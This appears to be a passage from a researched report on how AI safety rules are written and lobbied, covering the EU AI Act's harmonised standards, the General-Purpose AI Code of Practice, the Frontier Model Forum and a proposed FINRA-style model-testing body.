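The difference can change a company's decision. Suppose a company sells software that monitors pupils during online exams and wrongly flags some pupils with nervous tics as cheats. Refunds and complaints cost the company €50,000 a year, and a fix would cost €400,000. If the company is managing risks to its own objectives, it may reasonably leave the software alone. Under the AI Act, it must first ask how often the software wrongly accuses pupils and what happens to them afterwards. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for companies to assess the consequences for individuals and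 society, so a careful company might reach the same decision under either text. But the international standard lets the company weigh those consequences against its other objectives. The expert on both committees said this would have allowed companies to "balance off profit against human rights".

Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, raised a second problem. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act deals with products. A company could have excellent procedures for training staff and reviewing policy and still sell a badly tested system. This contrast is slightly overstated, because Article 17 of the act also covers an organisation's procedures. The important question is whether the procedures must lead to a product that complies with the act, and ISO/IEC 42001 was not written with that aim.

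The third complaint was that SC 42 writes too many recommendations and too few requirements. Only requirements help a company earn the presumption of conformity. The expert on both committees blamed lobbying, saying that "requirements cost industry a lot of money". Hallensleben put it more gently: "Many stakeholders prefer standards that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements."

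This complaint fits SC 42's work in general better than it fits ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, contains only guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and auditors certify companies against it. But a company decides which of the listed controls apply to it and may omit the others if it gives reasons, so two certified companies can have implemented quite different controls.

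The Commission sided with the objectors. It concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 and the act had "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system, and ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21 agreed to go through the material line by line and follow the international text where it could. By then the argument had delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

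### What Europe wrote instead

The result is EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard for the AI Act.

| | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | SC 42 | JTC 21 |
| Intended users | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Purpose | Managing AI responsibly within an organisation | Meeting the AI Act's duty on quality management |
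| Main concern | Risks to the organisation's objectives | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Presumption of conformity | Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 | Possible, once the Commission cites it |

A good deal of safety content survived, mainly because legislators had put it in the act. Article 17 requires a provider to specify the tests it will run before, during and after development, and how often it will run them. The provider must also plan how to monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. JTC 21 could explain these duties but could not delete them. If a draft left one out, the Commission could refuse to cite the standard or cite it with a restriction. NIST's drafters had no such statute, so if a lobbyist persuaded them to cut a sentence, no law required them to restore it.

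European experts on JTC 21 raised the objections, but the Commission's ruling probably decided the matter, because no company would gain much from a harmonised standard that the Commission refused to cite. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that their work in the groups was improving the protection of fundamental rights. They may well be right, but the drafting papers are confidential, so outsiders can't link any clause of EN 18286 to a trade union, consumer group or company.

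JTC 21 also put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption as an ordinary European standard, a partial win for the companies that wanted it. The enquiry closed in February 2026. According to ETUC's newsletter, the standard is not meant to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, but a customer who sees "EN ISO/IEC 42001" on a certificate may not know that.

The draft of EN 18286 failed its public enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. Too few national bodies voted for it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The draft attracted 1,288 comments, and JTC 21 set aside five days in London in March to discuss requests to reconsider the editor's replies. The published result does not show whether national bodies voted no because they found the draft too weak, too strict or badly written. The vote is still evidence against the idea that national bodies approve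 whatever the working groups send them.

CEN and CENELEC later published the standard, which a fact sheet on Luxembourg's government site Portail Qualité lists as EN 18286:2026. Providers that follow it gain a legal presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Until then, following it is only good practice. In February 2026, before the standard was published, the Commission wrote that it had not cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act in the Journal. Whether it has since cited EN 18286 is unconfirmed.

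EN 18286 is unlikely to settle how much risk is acceptable. Hallensleben said standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak, the civil liberties researcher, gave the example of a standard that lists the steps for finding and treating bias in a dataset. A company could complete every step and still produce a system that discriminates.

The harder decisions are made in the separate standard on risk management, prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft). According to ETUC's newsletter, it sets out methods for judging whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk", with explicit attention to vulnerable people. If the methods let each provider set its own limit on acceptable risk, Europe will have repeated NIST's approach, but with legal force. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and wording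 clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, so a standard that let providers set their own limits would have trouble passing.

### Late standards and a later deadline

The Commission had wanted all the standards in 2025. None of the main ones was ready, as ETUC's February 2026 newsletter shows.

| Draft | Subject | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Failed its enquiry vote |
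| prEN 18228 | Risk management | With the Commission, before enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission, before enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Still in drafting, due at the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | Still in drafting, due at the Commission by 15 June |

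CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work in October 2025, when their boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts who were already active, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards also agreed that a standard could skip the Formal Vote if its enquiry vote was positive, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so it should not have qualified for that shortcut without a further vote.

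CEN and CENELEC called the decision exceptional and said they had consulted the Annex III organisations. It may have been the only way to finish in time, but it left the working group with less influence, because the group received a nearly finished text for final comments instead of writing it. The people who were "already active" were also likely to be those whose employers could spare them. Without the Formal Vote, national bodies lost a last chance to reject a text.

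In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, as part of a package that ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes as an effort to reduce administrative burdens on business. The EU has since postponed the duties for uses that the act itself lists, such as hiring and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It has postponed those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

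The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other help, with those two dates as the latest possible. That would have given a company on JTC 21 a reason to work slowly, because each month of delay in the committee could have postponed its own duties by a month. Legislators removed this incentive by choosing fixed dates instead.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately delayed JTC 21 because they preferred to keep the work at ISO and IEC. The best evidence is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which took up more than a year and began with a proposal that those companies favoured. But the disagreement may have been sincere, since a company that believed ISO/IEC 42001 was good enough would have blamed the other side for the delay.

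The companies' interests were also mixed. Late standards helped to justify a postponement, which saved the companies money. But the delay in the standards also left every provider without a presumption of conformity, which a multinational with a large legal department can handle better than a firm of twenty people.

Other causes don't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. JTC 21 received its request in May 2023, when legislators were still changing the bill it had to work from, and the Commission amended the request in 2025. Nobody had written harmonised standards on fundamental rights before. Few people write the standards. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty members followed the work and at most five wrote standards.

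The Commission's scrutiny also took time. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission was pressing for the "long-overdue" standards, but if the committee had moved faster by ignoring the Commission's objections, it would have produced texts that the Commission could not cite.

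Deliberate delay is therefore possible but unproven. JTC 21's minutes would help to test this, because they would show who reopened settled points and how often, but they are not public.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to disclose the employers of JTC 21's experts, the clients of its consultants, and the committee's minutes and working papers. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committee.

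Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September with a letter to the Commission's President titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that the Commission must subject the drafting of harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

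In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission now accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and its own staff would assess the finished standards. To assess earlier standards, it had used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has people on JTC 21 and works for companies with an interest in the result.

The Commission conceded little on secrecy. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the court's reasoning doesn't extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It also argued that disclosing those papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. The legal argument is respectable, but it gives the public a right to see a standard only after the drafting is over, which doesn't help anyone who wants to influence the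 text.

The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to adopting the rules in full, but Corporate Europe Observatory mainly demanded disclosure. JTC 21 could require experts to name their employer or client and still let them take part.

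In the European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, dated 30 April 2026 and published on 13 May, Anjinho welcomed the "detailed response" but said that important issues remained. The court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

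In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted its work to include more of civil society. However, she encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

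The Ombudsman's finding covers only how the Commission supervised CEN and CENELEC, because she investigates EU institutions and the two standards bodies are private. She did not find that JTC 21 was balanced or free from capture by companies. Her suggestions are not binding, and a consultant on JTC 21 can still keep a client's name secret unless the standards bodies change their rules.

### The Commission's fallback

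Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, including one that does too little to protect fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if no suitable standard is cited in the Official Journal and none is expected within a reasonable time. Following the specifications brings the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

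Common specifications would make the lobbying more visible. Commission officials would draft the text, representatives of the member states would vote on it, and the EU's rules on access to documents would apply to the Commission's papers. But the Commission would lose some of the free engineering knowledge that companies bring to JTC 21 and would have to find staff to replace it. Companies would still lobby, but they would target officials instead of fellow experts.

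The Commission's power to write common specifications is useful even if it never does so, because a company that blocks a strict clause in JTC 21 risks having officials write a stricter one without its input. But the threat works only if companies believe it, and in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to cover the gaps, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

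## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which people can use for many tasks. Providers of these models must generally keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers specific to what those models can do. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

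These duties applied from 2 August 2025, before any harmonised standards existed for them. The act therefore provides for a code of practice, a voluntary document that describes one way to comply until standards are ready. Using a code was also a political choice. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, traces the code to a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023. It says legislators used that negotiation to weaken most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI and left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

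The Commission promised companies that sign the code a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Companies that don't sign must still obey the act. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that regulators may look at them more closely, because they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

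A signatory can use the code to show how it complies, but the code does not give the legal protection that a harmonised standard would. The final text of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". *EU's AI Code of Practice* (Maiziere, 2025) went further, telling readers of the British trade association techUK that following the code can provide a presumption of conformity.

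### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governing it within a company. The AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired those three groups.

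The experts wrote the text themselves, whereas in JTC 21 company employees can edit the standards. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) lists an absence of financial interests among the criteria for selecting the experts. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI, gave them legal advice and organisational support.

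Euronews (2025) reported that about 1,000 participants could give feedback. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first before the November draft.

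Unlike NIST's drafts, the December draft includes boxes in which the chairs explain what they changed and what people had asked for. The boxes refer to "providers" or "other stakeholders" and do not name companies. They are still better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a letter and a later draft, because the drafters give the reason for a change.

### From December to July

| Subject | December 2024 draft | July 2025 safety chapter | Direction |
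|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Five, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Four, without discrimination | Weaker on discrimination |
| Outside assessment before release | For "a subset of the systemic risks" | For each systemic risk, "unless" one of two exceptions applies | Mostly stronger |
| Risk thresholds | Where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" | Tiers that "are measurable" | Mixed |
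| Safety margin | Considered when judging safeguards for unacceptable risks | Part of every decision on whether a risk is acceptable | Stronger |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | First report "not later than" 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Stronger |

### Discrimination comes off the list

The code's risk list included large-scale discrimination in November 2024, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In December the chairs listed it beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of human oversight. Google and Microsoft then sent confidential papers to EU member states asking for discrimination to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory saw both papers and found that they made the request in identical words. The chairs made discrimination optional in March 2025 and kept it off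 the main list in July.

The request, the timing and the direction of the change are all consistent with influence, so the case for it is fairly strong. The identical wording also suggests that the two competitors coordinated. One could have copied the other, or a trade association could have drafted the passage for both, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify a common author.

The AI Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a crude hiring tool can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. The chairs and vice-chairs may have dropped discrimination for this legal reason, without being influenced by Google or Microsoft. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. But the act's definition also mentions a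 model's reach, and hundreds of employers that screen applicants with the same model could all reproduce its bias.

The code still mentions discrimination. A signatory must list possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and must draw on examples that include non-discrimination. It then decides which of these risks are systemic and describes the process to the AI Office. A signatory that concludes discrimination isn't a systemic risk does not have to test for it under the code, though the AI Office can question that conclusion.

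The chairs widened the definitions of some of the other risks. The weapons category now covers accidents as well as attacks. Manipulation now includes targeting "high-stakes decision-makers", such as ministers or central bankers, as well as large populations. The chairs also replaced loss of oversight with loss of control, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

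### Outside evaluators

Under the December draft, a provider needed outside assessors only if its own staff lacked the expertise or information, or if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. The chairs explained that providers had called outside assessment onerous and said there were too few assessors. Providers also feared that it would become a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory testing, and the chairs tried to satisfy both sides by requiring outside assessment only in certain cases.

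The July chapter normally requires outside evaluation. A signatory can skip it for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know the reference model's design and safeguards, which in practice rules out most comparisons with a rival's closed model.

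The other exception applies when a signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The December draft would only have required the signatory to justify relying on its own assessment.

Samwald and colleagues also considered it appropriate to give evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, with access where needed to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who tests only the public version may see the model refuse a request and learn little about what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

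Some of the wording became weaker between the December draft and the July text. The December draft would have had outsiders conduct "relevant parts of risk assessment", which is broader than evaluating the model. It also included an explicit promise that they could report their results without retaliation. The July text limits that explicit promise to evaluators who test a model after its release. A company normally can't delay publication of these evaluators' results by more than 30 business days, compared with a 60-day notice period in the December draft.

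Trade associations lost most of this argument. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that industry bodies were still complaining about "burdensome" external risk assessments in March, but the July chapter kept the assessments. The participants who had asked for mandatory testing got much of what they wanted, although the chairs never identified those participants.

### Thresholds and margins

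The December draft asked each provider to define an unacceptable tier for every risk it identified. Where possible, all signatories were to use the same scale and follow any guidance from the AI Office on where unacceptable risk begins. The July chapter drops the common scale. Each signatory sets its own tiers, bases them on what a model can do, and includes at least one that its model has not yet reached.

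The safety margin became more important. Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps novices with laboratory work that could lead to a biological weapon. It sets a tier at the point where novices using the model complete 40% of the steps in a test task. In its tests they complete 33%, but the testers may not have found the best way to use the model, so the developer adds a margin of ten percentage points. It must then treat the result as 43% and apply the safeguards it had planned for the tier. With a five-point margin, the result would have been 38%, below the tier.

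The July chapter requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. The margin must be "appropriate" and account for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people might bypass. The developer has to explain its choice to the AI Office, which gives officials something specific to challenge. But a company can still choose a convenient margin first and justify it afterwards.

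A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, it must take measures that can include withholding or recalling the model. By contrast, the US AI Safety Institute had weakened its advice on thresholds and on cancelling a release. But under the Code, as under NIST's framework, the developer still makes the initial judgment of what is acceptable.

No known letter explains these changes. The chairs' notes from December record only that some respondents found the scope and structure of the safety framework unclear. A company might have disliked the common scale because it made comparison with competitors easy. The chairs may equally have found that nobody could yet build one, because companies use different tests and a score of 40% on one may not mean the same as 40% on another.

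### Days to report an incident

The July chapter sets these deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights

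A company must report if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model was involved. Under the December draft it could wait until it had confirmed the suspicion. The chairs also extended the time for keeping records from twelve months to five years. The new deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company can postpone them by investigating slowly, although it has also committed to tracking incidents.

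Respondents had been positive about the December version but wanted clearer rules on what to report and how. That request could have come from either side. The deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days closely follow those the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, so they more likely came from the act than from lobbyists.

### Changes that providers did get

The best-documented concessions to providers concern paperwork and timing. Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a report for the AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards. In November the chairs wanted that report to match the one the company used for its own decisions. Respondents objected that this was onerous and could lead legal departments to make staff get approval before researching a risk. The chairs dropped the requirement in December. The objection is reasonable, because needing approval may deter staff from doing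 the research.

Providers also worried that sending the report in advance would suggest they needed permission to release a model. In December, the chairs clarified that the report was due only by the time of release, though they encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. By July, a signatory acting in good faith could send the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline, provided it sent an interim version at once. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but the AI Office might not see the test results until after the model is released.

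Whistleblowing rules also became weaker. The December draft had a separate commitment on reporting channels and protection from retaliation. In the July chapter, informing staff of the whistleblower policy and not retaliating against them are only examples of a healthy risk culture. EU whistleblower law still applies, but the chairs said on publication day that the law left gaps and asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel. They did not say who, if anyone, wanted the separate commitment removed.

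### Workshops for the companies

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that large technology companies had used privileged access to weaken the code. Fifteen American companies were reportedly invited to the provider workshops, making up nearly half of the invitation list. About 350 other organisations were limited to larger meetings, where they submitted questions through an app and voted on them. The AI Office normally took up the ten questions with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis.

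Sources who spoke to the two groups said they never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. The European Commission disclosed the workshops themselves in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, which offered dedicated ones to providers and national representatives and announced plans to invite civil society and downstream companies to others. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends free expression, said civil society got a single workshop, after the March draft, and learned there that only minor changes were still possible.

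Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Other stakeholders did have more participants, but a company that can discuss a clause with the chair for an hour has a large advantage over a charity that can only post a question in an app.

Meeting the providers separately made sense. The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 of them would have systemic risk duties, and those companies knew best whether a proposed test was workable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. However, the other participants couldn't read the minutes, and these reasons don't explain why.

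The companies would have had leverage even without the workshops, because a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative thought the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

On 30 June, shortly before the Code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Comparing the December and July texts cannot show whether those companies softened wording that the chairs had added in between.

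### Pressure from associations and Washington

Trade associations lobbied national governments as well as the drafters. BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy that copyright was the "make or break" chapter. The German parliament's lobby register contains a paper titled *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which called the December draft "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". This lobbying was useful to the associations because national representatives met the chairs during the drafting and their governments would have to approve the code.

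The companies seem to have won more on copyright. In March, the chairs replaced a duty to carry out copyright due diligence on third-party datasets with one to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had objected to the earlier measures. An AI governance specialist at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had also resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less fiercely than the copyright rules.

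The American government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Any late weakening could therefore reflect diplomatic pressure, the companies' own lobbying or both. The two are hard to separate when the companies have also lobbied Washington.

### The consultants

The Commission hired three outside organisations to help the AI Office run the process. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to companies the code would cover.

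| Contractor | Ties to model providers |
|---|---|
| Wavestone, a French consultancy and the lead contractor | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant; it also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business |
| Intellera, an Italian consultancy | Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought it in April 2024 |
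| Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank | Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members, at €15,000 to €30,000 a year |

Earlier reporting said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. That could be true if French companies paid for the Copilot work. Wavestone would still have had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft, which gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already supporting the AI Office.

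The contractors prepared meetings, collected questions and managed communications. According to insiders, they also reviewed or summarised written comments. They could have influenced the text through this work, because a chair facing 354 submissions may rely on a summary and never see an argument it omits. The report gives no example of a distorted summary, and the chairs made the drafting decisions. The ties are evidence of a possible conflict of interest but not of any change in the code. Comparing the summaries with the original comments would be a good way to check for distortion.

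Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the two groups that such ties are not illegal and are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they could still be a political problem, and wanted to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. The Commission had asked about conflicts of interest in its request for bids.

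Wavestone refused to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer the questions about conflicts. Intellera and the think tank did not reply to the two groups, and the Commission had not replied by the time the groups published. The groups complained that the Commission had still not responded by June, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). They then took the matter to the European Ombudsman, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). The Ombudsman complaint was separate from the one about JTC 21, and its outcome is unconfirmed.

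In their statement on publication day, the chairs and vice-chairs did not address the allegations. They described themselves as independent experts who had used feedback from providers, civil society and other experts, and had made "difficult trade-offs" under legal constraints. They considered the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

### What companies still have to do

The safety chapter remains demanding by the standards of voluntary frameworks. Signatories must assess their own safety framework at least once a year and normally update the report on their most capable models every six months. For each relevant evaluation, they must give the AI Office at least five random samples of test inputs and the model's outputs, which lets officials check whether a reassuring score matches the model's answers.

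Signatories must also protect unreleased models from theft. Their defences should at least withstand a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. NIST left this kind of specific benchmark out of its general framework.

Academics and civil society contributed to this content. The chairs included academics, and hundreds of outside organisations could comment on their drafts. The Dutch non-profit ALLAI says in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that it contributed to the safety section through consultations and working groups, where its expert Catelijne Muller presented several times. This shows that a non-profit could contribute to the substance, but not that any particular clause came from ALLAI.

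Companies may also have influenced the chapter through their existing policies. In the European Commission's December draft, the chairs listed industry best practice among their sources. Building on what companies already do makes a code easier to follow, but it also lets their earlier choices help determine how much the code requires. The code is still worth having, because a signatory that abandons a commitment has to explain itself to the AI Office, whereas a company can abandon an internal policy whenever it likes.

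### Signatories and enforcement

The day after publication, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. By 30 July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral AI had committed to signing and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties.

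Meta had called the December draft "regulatory overreach", and its refusal suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted. The refusal is weaker evidence about the safety chapter, because Meta may have objected mainly to the copyright rules.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over new models in August 2026 and will gain them over models already on the market in August 2027, under the timetable in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). No enforcement decision based on the code appears to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office may be using the code extensively in private, since signatories send it their full reports and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

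The AI Office needs enough staff to read those reports critically. When the code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the act to 200. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because the office has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it supervises.

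## Self-regulation by the leading AI companies

Independent experts drafted the EU's code while companies lobbied them. The leading AI developers also write their own safety guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers chambers of commerce and other business leagues. These organizations must promote their members' common business interests and may lobby. Only companies that develop frontier models can join the Forum, so hospitals that use the models and groups that campaign on their dangers have no vote.

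Much of the Forum's output is technical. Its 2025 reports cover how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, how to set risk thresholds, which safeguards to use and how to work with outside assessors. The Forum also deals directly with governments. It joined NIST's AI safety consortium in 2024 and responded in 2026 to NIST's request about securing AI agents.

The technical reports may matter more than the letters, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and a forum of the largest developers is well placed to establish that consensus. But SB 53 does not name the Forum, and the attorney general could use other sources to determine best practice.

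### A definition that resembles the Forum's

At its launch, the Forum defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Three months later, while preparing an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a summit declaration that defined frontier AI in nearly the same words.

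British officials may well have borrowed the term from the Forum, but no known public record shows that the Forum or any of its members asked them to. Researchers were also using the term, so the Forum's text and the declaration could have a common source.

If officials did borrow the definition, they broadened it. Read literally, the Forum's version covers only models that are better than any existing one, while the officials' phrase "match or exceed" also covers the best models already on the market. Both versions are poorly suited to safety work because a model that can help someone make a weapon drops out of the definition once newer models overtake it, even though it remains just as dangerous. This had little practical effect at Bletchley because the declaration imposed no duties on developers.

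### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with far more power than the Forum. The body would test the most advanced models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Hassabis had spent months privately briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials. They could all respond to the plan before it became public.

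At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", they could become compulsory, and a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The rules would cover every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight models. Most board members would be independent, and the rest would represent industry, government and open-source developers.

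The companies had a practical reason to support testing. A month earlier, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company negotiated for two and a half weeks to release them, with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. A developer could reasonably prefer a strict test with a known timetable to another improvised order, so a company that supports testing does not necessarily expect the tests to be weak.

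### Who supervises FINRA

Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA's members fund it, and a firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join.

Congress placed FINRA under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. FINRA must file its proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can block them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, inspect its work and overturn its penalties. A broker who loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal court.

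Suppose an AI standards body treated a model as dangerous if it helped novices complete 40% of the steps in a weapons-related test, and developers wanted to raise that threshold to 60%. Under FINRA's system, the body would have to publish the change and justify it to a federal agency. Biologists could object in writing, and anyone could later compare the developers' letters with the final rule. Without a supervisor, the body's board could adopt the new threshold at a private meeting.

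The law may also require a federal supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without that review. A private body that could keep AI models off the market would face a similar challenge.

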